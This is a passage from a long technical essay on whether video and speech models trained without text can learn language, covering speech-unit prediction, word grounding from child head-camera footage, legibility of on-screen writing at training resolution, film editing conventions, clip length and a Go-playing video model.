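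A large multilingual collection can also contain little speech in any one language. *YODAS v3* (2026) describes a collection of more than a million hours of multilingual speech from YouTube. Its makers searched for videos in a way that balanced the languages, and collected a median of 5,180 hours per language. English has roughly 17,000 hours, or about 150 million words if the speech is continuous, which is about one and a half times the BabyLM organisers' figure for a 13-year-old. This word count is probably too high, because many of the longest videos are recordings of live streams. The hours for single languages are also rough, because the makers relied on YouTube's language settings instead of checking each recording. Welsh, for example, is listed with about 25,000 hours, more than English.

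Children can learn a language from 100 million words, but they also get answers when they speak, which recordings don't provide. A network may not be able to learn a language from the same number of words. Whether it can depends on how efficiently it learns from sound.

### How a network can learn words and grammar from sound

A network can learn something about language from recordings that nobody has transcribed. The usual method has three steps.

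1. An encoder network turns the sound into numerical features. A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 a second. The encoder learns by latent prediction, with stretches of sound hidden instead of patches of video. The result is a set of features for every 20 milliseconds or so.
2. A clustering program sorts these features into a few hundred groups and gives each group a number. Two people saying "ba" produce different sound waves, but many of the resulting features fall into the same groups. A sentence becomes a string of numbers such as 41, 7, 230, 12.
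3. A second network learns to predict the next number in the string from the ones before it, exactly as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

Written out, the last step minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(u_t \mid u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is the sound unit at position $t$. Nothing in this expression refers to words, but words help to reduce it. Suppose that in a set of recordings the sound "ba" is followed by "by" 40% of the time, while no single sound follows "baby" more than 2% of the time. A network that has picked up this pattern predicts well inside the word and poorly at its end, so it has in effect found where the word stops.

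Grammar comes from patterns over longer distances. After "the dogs near the gate", the sound of "are" is more likely than the sound of "is". To predict it, the network has to keep some trace of the plural "dogs" while it processes three other words.

Plural agreement is much harder to learn from sound than from text. At 25 units a second, an average word takes up ten units, whereas a text model needs only one or two tokens. The three words between "dogs" and "are" therefore become about 30 units. Most of the prediction error comes from incidental details such as the speaker's accent, pace and pauses, so the one clue that would teach the network about plurals contributes very little to the total.

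Cuervo and Marxer (2024) found in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* that a speech model's prediction error during training was closely related to its later scores on tests of grammar and meaning. They used this relationship to project how the scores would rise with more computing power, and to estimate the scale at which speech models would match the English of text models. Linguistic ability improved up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech models than in text models. At worst, a speech model could need about a thousand times as much extra computing as a text model for the same improvement. The estimate applies to the methods of 2024, and Cuervo and Marxer were already testing two possible remedies, coarser sound units and synthetic recordings designed to teach meaning.

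*Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) examined several dozen text models that were further trained on sequences that switch between speech and writing. They improved more efficiently with added computing power than models trained on speech alone. But this efficiency comes from the text, because the models had already learned the language from it and only had to learn how it sounds.

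The video models most likely to understand the speech in their footage have the weakest claim to be language-free. It is far cheaper to build a model that follows speech by starting from text, but that model has then had language supervision. Training on raw sound instead preserves the claim that the model learned without text, but on the evidence so far it produces much weaker language ability for the same money.

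### Attaching words to things

A network trained only on sound might learn that "ball" is a word and that "the" often comes before it, but it would have nothing to connect the word to round objects. Video can supply that connection because people often talk about what is in front of them.

The standard method trains an image encoder and a sound encoder together. The program takes a batch of scenes along with the utterances that accompanied them, and the two encoders learn to give matching pairs similar features. If $s(v_i, a_j)$ is the similarity between scene $i$ and utterance $j$, the error for scene $i$ is

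$$-\log \frac{e^{s(v_i, a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(v_i, a_j)}}$$

If four utterances all seem equally similar to the scene, the fraction is one quarter and the error is about 1.39. The error falls towards zero as the right utterance's similarity to the scene rises above that of the other three. A model can't tell from one scene with a ball which part of "look at the ball" refers to the ball. Over many scenes, though, "ball" occurs mostly with balls, while "look" occurs with all kinds of things.

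In 2018, David Harwath and colleagues trained a network on photographs and about 400,000 recordings of people describing them aloud. The network received only raw audio, with no transcripts, and learned to match the spoken names of objects to the parts of the picture that showed them. But the speakers had been asked to describe what they saw, so the recordings were spoken captions. Ordinary conversation is less helpful, since a parent may say "don't forget your coat" because the coat is nowhere in sight.

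In the best-known test on ordinary conversation, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University (2024) used 61 hours of head-camera video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired frames with about 37,500 utterances, mostly things adults had said to the child, and trained a network on them by the matching method. Given a word and four pictures from the child's own surroundings, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It scored about 35% on photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked quite different from anything in the video. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the network did no better than chance, which confirms that it had learned from the pairing.

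The result is impressive because sixty-one hours is about 1% of the child's waking time over those months. However, the network learned from written transcripts rather than sound. The words were already separated and spelled consistently, so it never had to solve the problem that slows speech models down. By the standard applied earlier to captions, it had language supervision.

Aw and colleagues' BabyZWM trained on the same kind of footage, but with no words in any form. Its 868 hours of recordings would have held nearly 8 million words if every minute had contained speech, and the model learned from none of them. It still judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, and it scored close to 100% on most categories of a test in which a hand pushes, lifts or supports objects. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. A model can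 evidently learn a good deal about how objects behave without learning their names.

These methods work best for teaching the names of visible things. Vong and colleagues tested 22 categories of such things, which suit the matching method because a ball, for example, looks much the same whoever is talking about it. "Promise", "sorry" and "tomorrow" have no characteristic appearance, so a system would have to learn them from how people use them with other words and from what people do afterwards, possibly days later and off camera. Words like these matter most to the worry about human values, so the ability to match "cup" to a cup does little to address that worry.

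### Telling babble, words and understanding apart

A model that produces convincing speech may not have learned any words. In 2016, DeepMind trained its audio generator WaveNet on speech without text, and it produced babble with human-sounding rhythm and intonation but no meaning. A simple way to detect this is to have a model continue a recording, then play the result to people who speak the language and people who don't. If only the people who don't speak it take the result for real speech, the model has learned what the language sounds like and little else.

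Researchers can test word recognition with pairs such as "brick" and "blick", which both sound like English words, although only "brick" is one. The same voice says both, and the model passes if it gives the real word a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score near 50% over many pairs means that the model has not learned which sound sequences are words. A video encoder that does not produce probabilities needs a probe instead, which should be tested on speakers not used to train it. A model can pass either test without knowing what the words mean.

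Understanding requires getting the meaning of a whole sentence right. A good test of this uses sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the cup is on the book" and "the book is on the cup." A model that only associates "cup" and "book" with the right objects will match both sentences equally well to a picture of either arrangement, so it will score 50%, which is chance.

An experimenter can test whether speech changes the predictions of a world model with sound. The experimenter films a person sitting in front of two identical cups while someone off camera says "the left one, please", and stops the clip before the person moves. The experimenter then replaces "left" with "right" in the same voice and leaves every frame unchanged. If the predicted hand goes to the other cup, the spoken word has changed the model's prediction. The speaker must stay out of view, because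 a glance towards the cup could reveal the answer. In a second version, the speaker asks for "the one you didn't use yesterday" after an earlier clip has shown which cup that was. This version would be much harder to pass by linking one sound to one direction.

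## Measuring the writing on screen and testing whether a model learns to read it

A video model trained without sound still receives any words that appear in the picture. Subtitles, shop signs, food labels and phone screens all reach it as coloured shapes. If 2% of a million hours of video had subtitles that kept pace with continuous speech, at 150 words a minute, the footage would contain 180 million written words, more than a child hears by the age of 13. Whether a model can learn from these words depends on what its training rewards and how sharp the letters are in its input.

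### How predicting a frame can reward learning letters

Suppose a clip shows a café sign, and the training program hides the lower half of the last letter, leaving "CAF" and a shape that could be the top of an E or an F. The two letters differ only in the bottom stroke, which might cover 12 pixels. A network that predicts pixels and treats E and F as equally likely will output mid-grey for those 12 pixels, with a squared error of 0.25 each, or 3 in total. A network that has learned which letters tend to follow "CAF" predicts the stroke and avoids the error. Learning some spelling therefore improves the network's predictions, even though the shapes are never labelled as letters.

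In ordinary footage this reward is tiny. In the earlier example, the windblown tree added 1,000 units of error per frame and the missing stroke added 3. The balance changes when the picture contains only text. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a network that learns from images of writing. A program draws each passage as a long strip of text and hides some patches of the strip, and the network reconstructs the missing pixels. The passages came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. According to *Pixology* (2024), PIXEL's training hides runs of neighbouring patches instead of single ones to force the network to learn more abstract features of language. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) found that drawing two characters in each patch improved results on tests of meaning. It also found clear similarities between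 the network's internal representations and those of BERT, a model trained on ordinary text. A network can therefore learn a good deal of language from pixels alone if the pictures are pages of prose.

Most writing in video stays still from frame to frame. If any visible frame shows a whole sign, the model can copy a stroke that is hidden in another frame without learning to spell. V-JEPA 2's training prevents this by hiding the same region throughout a clip. Subtitles change, but usually to a new sentence that even a fluent reader could not predict. A model probably learns more from scrolling text or a hand writing on a whiteboard, because the letters already visible narrow down the next ones.

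Latent prediction can remove the reward for telling letters apart. If the encoder represents the hidden region only as "pale lettering on a dark board", the network can predict that representation perfectly without distinguishing E from F. But the encoder may also preserve the letters, so researchers have to measure how much it keeps.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, compared six methods of pretraining an encoder for handwriting recognition, using the same encoder design for each. One was the V-JEPA 2 method, for which they cut each line of handwriting into vertical strips and treated the strips as video frames. They froze each encoder and trained a small network to transcribe six collections of manuscripts from its features. After pretraining on real handwriting, the character error rate was 5.5% for MAE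 (the best pixel-prediction method), 10.6% for V-JEPA 2, and 14.7% for I-JEPA (a latent-prediction method for still images).

Latent prediction therefore weakened the information about letters but left most of it in place. The gap also depended on the training data. When the encoders learned from 12.5 million computer-generated lines instead, the error rates were about 8.4% for MAE and 8.7% for the V-JEPA 2 method.

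The same study offers an explanation for the advantage of predicting pixels. In pictures of handwriting, the strokes vary most from one image to the next. Whatever varies most contributes most to squared pixel error, so minimising that error pushes the encoder to preserve the strokes. In a street scene, people, cars and sky account for far more of the variation than a shop sign does, so predicting pixels probably helps less with reading the sign.

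### How much writing survives at training resolution

Developers usually shrink video before training on it, and small lettering may not survive. Take a frame with 1,080 lines, the standard for high-definition video, and shrink it to 256 lines. Large lettering 54 pixels high ends up at

$$54 \times \frac{256}{1080} \approx 13 \text{ pixels}$$

which is still easy to read. A sign with letters 20 pixels high, perfectly clear in the original, falls to about 5. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, assumed that a character needs at least 5 by 5 pixels to be clear, so the sign is at the limit.

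Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 mostly on 256-pixel frames and raised the resolution to 384 pixels in the final phase. At 384 pixels, the letters on the small sign would be about 7 pixels high. V-JEPA 2 divides its input into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each covering two frames. At 256 pixels, one patch could hold a whole short word from the small sign, and the encoder would have to represent that word along with everything else in the patch.

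Many video generators lose further detail because they work on a compressed version of each clip. Wu and colleagues measured this loss after excluding the tiniest and least legible words. They shrank each video to 256 lines, enlarged it again and ran text-recognition software on it. The software still read 88% of the words correctly, and 76% of the smallest group. They then passed the video through the compressors that several generators use as well. With HunyuanVideo's compressor, the figures fell to 61% overall and 27% for the smallest words. With a version of Nvidia's Cosmos compressor that reduces the frame's height and width sixteenfold, they were 19% and 0.5%. A generator trained with that Cosmos compressor could learn almost nothing from small writing, even if the original footage contained a lot of it.

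Reducing compression helped much more than training the compressor on more writing. In a test on still images, Wu and colleagues raised a compressor's accuracy from 3.0% to 26% by halving the compression along each side of the image. Adding 230,000 text-rich pictures to the training set instead raised it to 3.9%.

An auditor who wants to know how much writing a model was exposed to should therefore sample frames and shrink them to the training size before running text-recognition software on them. The auditor should also count each piece of writing only once, because a subtitle that stays up for two seconds appears in 48 frames at 24 frames a second. The sample should come from the footage left after filtering, since some developers discard clips with overlaid text. Assran and colleagues' filter was meant to reduce cartoon- and clipart-style footage, which may contain more titles and captions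 than live action.

### How Web-SSL learned to support reading from images alone

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to read better by seeing writing, without captions, comes from still images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a family of vision encoders called Web-SSL on 2 billion pictures from the web, without the accompanying text. For comparison, they trained CLIP encoders on the same pictures with the text. Most of the experiments used Web-DINO, a version that learns with the DINOv2 method and does not reconstruct pixels.

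To test whether writing in the pictures mattered, the team used a small vision-language model, SmolVLM2, to identify those with readable text. It flagged 50.3% of them. A stricter filter, for charts, tables or documents with readable text, left 1.3%. The team then trained the same 2-billion-parameter encoder separately on all the pictures, on the 50.3% and on the 1.3%. Each run processed 2 billion examples, so the smallest set, about 26 million pictures, was repeated roughly 77 times.

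The table shows the resulting scores. ChartQA contains questions about charts, TextVQA about writing in photographs, and DocVQA about scanned documents. OCRBench tests text recognition.

| Encoder and training pictures | Average | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| Web-DINO, any readable text (50.3%) | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
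| Web-DINO, charts and documents (1.3%) | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |
| CLIP, all pictures with their text | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |

The encoder trained without captions overtook the one trained with them when it was given the right pictures. The improvement was specific to reading. On tests of spatial and visual detail, Web-DINO scored 56.4 with all the pictures and 56.2 with the 1.3%, and its score on general questions fell slightly. If the smaller sets had contained better pictures in general, the other scores should have risen too.

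Part of the improvement probably reflects familiarity with charts more than with letters. Training only on pictures that contain any text raised OCRBench scores by 11.7 points, and narrowing the set further to charts and documents added only 2.1. ChartQA scores rose 8.1 points from the first step and 16.1 from the second. CLIP still scored higher on OCRBench.

Two other results from Fan and colleagues fit the explanation based on pixels and resolution. Encoders trained on the same data to reconstruct pixels beat Web-DINO on the reading tests at every size the team compared, although they did worse on other tests. When the team adapted their largest Web-DINO model to higher-resolution images, its average reading score rose from 39.4 at 224 pixels a side to 55.1 at 518, while its score on general questions rose by only a point.

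Fan and colleagues froze the encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and trained the combination on pictures with questions and answers, so the encoder did not answer these questions alone. The language model learned from this training which features corresponded to which words, and it could already spell and predict which words tend to occur together. An encoder trained only on ImageNet, whose pictures mostly show single objects, still scored about 45 on TextVQA with this setup, so the differences between encoders are more informative than the scores themselves. The scores can also understate what an encoder has learned, because the language model may not use all of it. Kim and colleagues found that their language model failed to use information about speed that a simple probe could read.

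Web-SSL shows that a network trained on uncaptioned still images can learn features useful for reading, and that it learns more of them when more of the images contain writing. But the team used a language-capable model to select the two smaller image sets. The results also do not establish that video prediction would teach the same features, particularly when the footage contains little writing or the frames are small.

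### Meta's experiment with raw video

An experiment at Meta came closer to testing video. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 7 million clips from YT-Temporal-1B, one of V-JEPA 2's sources. Each clip had 16 frames taken five seconds apart. A vision encoder turned the frames into a sequence of features, and the language model learned to predict each feature from the ones before it. The training used no captions and did not score the model on predicting text.

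The team then trained this model, and a copy that had skipped the video stage, on the same 3.9 million images with text. The video-trained model did better on every reading test. Its score rose from 43.8 to 52.0 on ChartQA, from 32.1 to 38.6 on DocVQA and from 45.5 to 51.1 on TextVQA.

Much of the model's reading ability could have come from sources other than the writing in the videos. Its vision encoder, SigLIP, had been trained on captions, and its language model, Qwen3, had been trained on trillions of words of text. Later training on images with text taught both versions to answer questions about pictures. The video stage may have helped mainly by adapting the language model to visual features before that training began.

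The other scores support this more general explanation. The video stage also raised the scores on SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, from 63.0 to 69.1, and on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, from 41.6 to 45.9. The score on OCRBench, the most direct test of text recognition, rose by only 3.2 points. In Web-SSL, by contrast, the gains were concentrated in reading.

A comparison with captions supports the same conclusion. In a separate run, Hwang and colleagues trained the language model to predict a caption of the next frame instead of its visual features. The instructions for these captions were to describe the action, with no need to mention the background or unrelated objects. The average image score was 53.5, compared with 53.8 after visual prediction and 48.7 without a video stage. Learning to predict lettering was therefore probably unnecessary for most of the average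 gain, though the average could hide a difference on the reading tests.

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first 30% of the video training. That fits a model adjusting to a new kind of input better than one steadily learning vocabulary from the footage, which should have kept improving. Hwang and colleagues say that experiments with shuffled frames are still needed to tell whether the order of events mattered or only the additional exposure to visual features. But shuffling would leave the writing in each frame intact, so it would not show how much the writing contributed.

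### Drawing letters, recognising words and understanding sentences

A video generator can fill a street with convincing signs without having learned to read them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VTR-Bench*, tested how well 11 generators draw text that a prompt spells out for them. The 300 prompts describe scenes such as advertisements, science videos and computer screens, with a median of about 100 words and symbols to draw in each. A vision-language model transcribes the writing in the finished video, and a program compares the result with the requested text. The score is the word error rate,

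$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words omitted} + \text{words added}}{\text{words requested}}$$

which Huang and colleagues cap at 1 for each video. If the prompt asks for "Shop closed on Monday" and the sign says "Shop closes on Monday", one word in four is wrong and the rate is 0.25.

The best generator, Wan3.0, had an overall error rate of 0.250. The next best, MiniMax H3, had 0.447, and eight of the other nine were at 0.88 or above. Kling v3.0 had learned what writing looks like but usually drew the wrong words. The transcribing model could read at least some of the writing on 79.6% of the signs, labels and other surfaces it checked in Kling's videos, but the error rate was 0.979.

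A low error rate would not show that a generator can read, because the prompt supplies the words and the generator can copy them into pictures without understanding them. All 11 models also accept written prompts, so their results can't show what a model learns from video alone. The test also can't rule out that a model has learned to read. V-JEPA 2, for example, cannot draw a letter, but its encoder may still distinguish one word from another.

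To test for word recognition, a researcher has to look at the features. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, did this for 14 image encoders, most of them trained without captions. They printed about 1,500 words on 96 background pictures and made a matching control for each, with the lettering scrambled into meaningless texture. For a word $w$, they computed

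$$\hat{\tau}_w = \frac{1}{96} \sum_{s=1}^{96} \left[ f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s) \right]$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x_s \oplus w$ is background $s$ with the word printed on it, and $\tilde{w}_s$ is the scrambled version. The subtraction removes the effects of the background and of having a patch of texture there at all. What remains is the encoder's response to the lettering. After subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary, the researchers checked which words ended up close together.

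The two largest versions of DINOv3, an encoder family trained on images alone, partly organised words by meaning. The nearest word to "germany" was "berlin". Across 60 countries, the capital was among the ten nearest words 60% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained network and 55% for a CLIP model trained on captions. The features for a printed word such as "tiger" also tended to align with those for photographs of what it names. A likely explanation is that words and things appear together in pictures, as on maps, packaging and travel posters.

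This ability seems to require a very capable encoder. DINOv2, MAE and the 1-billion-parameter version of Web-DINO almost never placed a capital near its country. In that Web-DINO model, the nearest words to "germany" were "hungary", "guyana" and "generous", so it had apparently grouped words by how they look. Even the largest DINOv3 models were influenced more by spelling than by meaning. For words like "torch", the ten nearest words included a synonym such as "flashlight" at most 10% of the time and a lookalike such as "touch" more than 60% of the time.

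These results show that a network trained without captions can learn some word meanings, but not that it can understand sentences, which is harder even for models trained on captions. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 sets, each containing a sentence, a picture of that sentence written out and a picture of the scene it describes. Their CLIP model matched the picture of the sentence to the same sentence as text more than 70% of the time, but to the right scene less than 10% of the time. A larger model matched the right scene about 20% of the time. Recognising a few distinctive words is often enough to match the text, while matching the scene depends more on what the words mean.

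For a video model, the comparison should be between predictions. An experimenter could film a person walking towards two doors, with a notice on the wall that reads "Use the left door", and edit the notice in a second copy to read "Never use the left door". A model that only associates "left door" with the door on the left will predict the same path in both. If a model's prediction shifts towards the other door in the second copy, and it makes the correct shift for many notices with different wording, it has learned something about what the sentences mean. This ability would matter for the safety question because written rules and apologies, like spoken ones, depend on how words combine.

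### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates what on-screen writing teaches a video model. Fan and colleagues changed the amount of writing by choosing different pictures, which also changed everything else in the pictures. Gjølbye and colleagues scrambled lettering to test finished encoders, but did not train any on scrambled lettering. The decisive experiment would train matched models on three versions of the same footage:

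1. In the first version, the writing stays as it was.
2. In the second, software finds every piece of writing and blurs it until no letter is legible.
3. In the third, software replaces each word with random letters in the same font, size and colour, and keeps them fixed to the sign as the camera moves.

The random letters have to differ from clip to clip. If "EXIT" always became "QZLP", the network could learn "QZLP" as the word for a way out, and the scrambled footage would still contain language, only in code. The software should also blur some patches that contain no writing, equally in all three versions, because otherwise the network could learn that a blur marks a sign. Everything else should be the same, including the starting weights and the order of the clips. The researchers would need to repeat each run from several starting points to measure how much the results vary by chance.

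They would then freeze the encoders and train identical probes on new pictures of words, in fonts that the probes had not been trained on. If $A$ is the accuracy of a probe, the total effect of the writing splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{blurred}} = (A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{scrambled}}) + (A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{blurred}})$$

The first part comes from real words and the second from letter shapes. Suppose a probe has to pick the printed word out of ten, and succeeds 60% of the time with the first encoder, 55% with the scrambled one and 20% with the blurred one. The writing would then contribute 40 points, 35 from exposure to letters and 5 from exposure to words. Scrambled letters should not help on a test of meaning, such as the one with countries and capitals, so any clear lead for the first encoder there would have to come from real words.

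A null result would be hard to interpret if the footage contained little writing or the frames were too small for it to be legible. The researchers should use a resolution at which their software can read most of the signs, and add a run on footage full of writing, such as subtitled films and recorded lectures. If the encoder learned nothing about words even from that run, the training method would be the likely obstacle. Doing every run once with pixel prediction and once with latent prediction would test this directly.

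The same encoders could then control a robot. An experimenter places two identical jars on a table, one labelled "SALT" and the other "SUGAR", and gives the planner a photograph of the sugar jar on a tray. If the encoder has discarded the lettering, moving either jar to the tray brings the scene equally close to the photograph, and the robot will choose the right one only half the time. If the robot reliably chooses the sugar jar, even when the jars are swapped, the writing has affected its actions. It could do this by matching the shapes of the letters, so the encoder trained on scrambled words might do just as well. To test for more than shape matching, the experimenter could replace the label in the photograph with a picture of sugar cubes.

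## Judging what editing, staging and games put into the footage

Even a silent clip with no writing in it is shaped by many human choices. Someone thought the event worth filming and chose where to put the camera and how much of the scene to show. The people on screen may be following a script, or repeating an action because the first attempt went wrong. An editor then cuts much of the recording and rearranges the rest, and the channel's owner decides whether to upload it.

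These choices change how often events appear in the footage. Suppose an event happens with probability $p$, and people keep a fraction $q$ of the takes in which it happens and all of the others. Its frequency in the published videos is then

$$p' = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

If cooks drop an egg in one take in 20, and publish only a tenth of those takes but all of the others, dropped eggs appear in about one published take in 190. A model that predicted the published footage perfectly would underestimate the risk of dropping an egg almost tenfold.

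### One cooking video, shot by shot

The table describes an invented 40-second video of someone making an omelette. The video has no sound or writing. Each row is a shot, meaning the footage between two cuts.

| Seconds | Picture | Choices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A fork cuts into a finished omelette | The editor moved the end to the beginning |
| 3–9 | Eggs, butter and a bowl on a clean worktop, from above; a hand takes an egg | The cook laid everything out first and kept the messy side of the kitchen out of the frame |
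| 9–14 | Two eggs crack into the bowl, in close-up | This is the second take, because shell fell into the bowl in the first |
| 14–17 | A whisk turns in smooth yellow egg | The editor left out most of the whisking |
| 17–24 | The egg sets in a pan | The editor left out heating the pan |
| 24–27 | The cook looks down and smiles | The cook acted this afterwards, over an empty pan |
| 27–32 | An omelette slides onto a plate | This is another omelette, because the first one tore |
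| 32–40 | A child eats at a table and grins | The cook asked the child to grin |

Drew and Soto-Faraco (2024), in *Perceptual oddities*, sort cuts into three kinds. The cut at 9 seconds is a continuity edit, because only the camera position changes. The cuts at 14 and 17 seconds skip time or change the place but continue the same action. The cut at 32 seconds starts a new action. Magliano and Zacks (2011), in *The impact of continuity editing in narrative film on event segmentation*, found that a change of action most affected where viewers thought one event ended and the next began, while jumps in space or time had only minor effects.

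At 3 seconds, the footage cuts from a partly eaten omelette to whole eggs. That order of events is physically impossible. It is predictable only because people who make cooking videos often show the result first, so a model that learned to expect it would have learned a human convention.

### Which conventions viewers have to learn

People who grew up with television follow such cuts without effort, so they can't easily tell which ones depend on convention. Schwan and Ildirar (2010), in *Watching Film for the First Time*, therefore tested 20 adults from isolated mountain villages in southern Turkey who had never seen film or television. The researchers showed them 14 short clips, asked what they had seen, and compared their answers with those of experienced viewers from the same region.

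*First-time film viewers give new insights how to comprehend film* (Knowledge Media Research Center, 2010) reports how people who had never watched films understood different clips. One clip showed a man looking right and then another man looking left, against the same background. Experienced viewers see two men looking at each other, but the first-time viewers described two unrelated scenes: "First, there was a man, then he was gone, and then, another man appeared." They also had trouble connecting the outside of a house with the room inside it. But they easily followed familiar activities, even when the film skipped time or alternated between two places. Schwan concluded that people have to practise watching films much as they practise reading and arithmetic.

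In later experiments, Ildirar and Schwan (2015) found that first-time viewers could connect two shots if an actor handed something to another actor across the cut, or if a woman lowered her head and the next shot showed shoes on the ground. Opening with a shot of both actors together did not help.

Ildirar and colleagues found in *Audio Facilitates the Perception of Cinematic Continuity by First-time Viewers* that sound helped a great deal. Once the two men greeted each other aloud, all 20 first-time viewers understood that they were standing face to face. Other sounds were less reliable. When hens clucked outside a house and the next shot showed two women eating indoors, only a quarter of the first-time viewers connected the two shots. Some viewers who saw a distant view of a pond and then a close-up of a bee reported a very large bee.

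Ildirar and Ewing (2018), in *Revisiting the Kuleshov Effect with First-Time Viewers*, tested whether viewers see emotion in a neutral face when the next shot shows something that stirs emotion. Their silent, eight-second sequences paired the face with a plate of soup, a gravestone or a little girl. Experienced viewers saw sadness in the face when the gravestone followed it, but reported no matching emotion for the soup or the girl. First-time viewers saw no connection between the shots.

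These were small groups of mostly elderly people with about two years of schooling. In the sound experiment, the experienced viewers were also younger and better educated, so film experience may not explain the whole difference. An earlier study by Renee Hobbs and colleagues found that inexperienced viewers understood a familiar story equally well with and without cuts, which fits the later results on familiar activities.

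A first-time viewer would probably follow the omelette from bowl to plate, but might not connect the opening shot or the grinning child to the rest. The Turkish villagers had decades of experience with people, houses and food, yet did not realize that the two men were facing each other. A video model that predicts the second man from the first has therefore probably learned to do so from film rather than from general knowledge of how people behave. A model trained without sound also lacks the dialogue that made the scene easy for the villagers to follow.

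### How data preparation removes the cuts

A model can learn these conventions only if the cuts remain in its training data, and many developers remove them. *Summer-22B* (2026) explains that abrupt transitions would make a model learn "discontinuous jumps" instead of smooth motion. The pipeline in *Sekai2* (2026) removes six seconds on either side of every detected cut and keeps continuous clips of up to two minutes. *FactorJEPA* (2026) allows no clip to cross a detected cut, even in street footage from the Global South.

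Assran and colleagues split YT-Temporal-1B at cuts for V-JEPA 2 and discarded scenes shorter than four seconds. That procedure would remove the opening shot, the whisk and the cook's smile from the omelette video. It would leave five separate clips, and the model would get no information linking them.

But Assran and colleagues describe this step only for YT-Temporal-1B. They list HowTo100M, the tutorials that made up the largest share of the training samples, as uncurated. If the training program takes four-second clips from random points in a tutorial, many will contain cuts. In the omelette video, a clip can start anywhere in the first 36 seconds, but it stays within one shot only if it starts during 11 of those seconds. The other 69% of starting points would produce a clip with at least one cut. Clips from English-language films would contain cuts even more often, since Drew and Soto-Faraco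 put the average shot in those films at under four seconds.

Some developers want their models to learn editing. *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026) describes 100,000 clips, mostly 6 to 12 seconds long, that keep consecutive shots in their original order. Speech and music continue across the cuts, as they do in a finished film.

Splitting footage at cuts also leaves in place every choice made within a shot. The worktop is still unnaturally clean, and the plate still holds the omelette that didn't tear. Filtering can also add framing. For a collection meant to teach human movement, NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes keeping a clip only if people appear in more than 40% of its frames, no frame shows more than eight people, and at least one person fills 3% of the picture. These rules exclude large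 crowds and distant figures, much as a camera operator might.

### How much story fits into a clip

The length of story a model can see at once is the number of frames $n$ divided by the number of frames per second $f$:

$$T = \frac{n}{f}$$

For most of its training, V-JEPA 2 trained on 4-second clips (16 frames at 4 frames a second). In the final phase, about 5% of the training steps, the clips lasted 16 seconds (64 frames). NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, an earlier relative of Cosmos3, generates 5.8-second clips (93 frames at 16 frames a second). *Time-JEPA* (2026) uses 12.8-second clips (64 frames at 5 frames a second).

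In four to six seconds, someone can crack an egg, hand over a cup or return a greeting. In 16 seconds, a man can drop his glove and a stranger can pick it up and give it back. A whole recipe does not fit in 16 seconds of continuous footage, but editing can compress one. In the omelette video, the 16 seconds after the egg-cracking begins cover several minutes of cooking. Ildirar and Ewing's eight-second sequences would also fit in 16 seconds, if the cuts were kept.

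A model can piece together some longer patterns from short clips. If one clip shows whole eggs becoming beaten eggs and another shows beaten eggs becoming an omelette, a planner could chain the two predictions because the beaten eggs appear in both clips. But if a man borrows a knife in the morning and returns it in the evening, the scene at noon may not show that he owes anyone a knife. Many obligations between people leave no visible trace, so a model trained on short clips would have difficulty learning them.

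Assran and colleagues also tried clips of 32 and 64 seconds and found no further improvement. But they measured this mostly with tests of naming an action or object, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would learn longer stories from longer clips.

### What VideoWorld learned from pictures of Go

A model can learn Go, an elaborate human invention, from silent video. In *VideoWorld*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter network on computer-drawn pictures of Go games, without hands, players or commentary. The games used a 9-by-9 board instead of the standard 19-by-19. The network learned to predict the next picture, together with a compact code for how the board would change over the next five moves. Without that code, a network of the same size played far worse.

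A second, small network compared the current and predicted pictures to select a move. It was trained on a small set of examples labelled with actions, so only the main network was trained without action labels.

The system made legal moves 99.7% of the time. In a tournament on the researchers' own benchmark, it earned an Elo rating of 2,317, against 2,253 for a version of the Go program KataGo tuned to a human 5-dan level. Ren and colleagues call this 5-dan professional level. A player with a rating lead of $d$ points can expect to win a share of games equal to

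$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The 64-point lead therefore corresponds to winning about 59% of games against the 5-dan version. Against the 9-dan version, whose rating the researchers fixed at 2,700, VideoWorld's expected win rate is about 10%. These results are impressive because KataGo searched ahead through possible moves and VideoWorld did not. Memorised positions do not explain them, since no position from move 30 onwards in 400 games against the 9-dan version had appeared in the training data.

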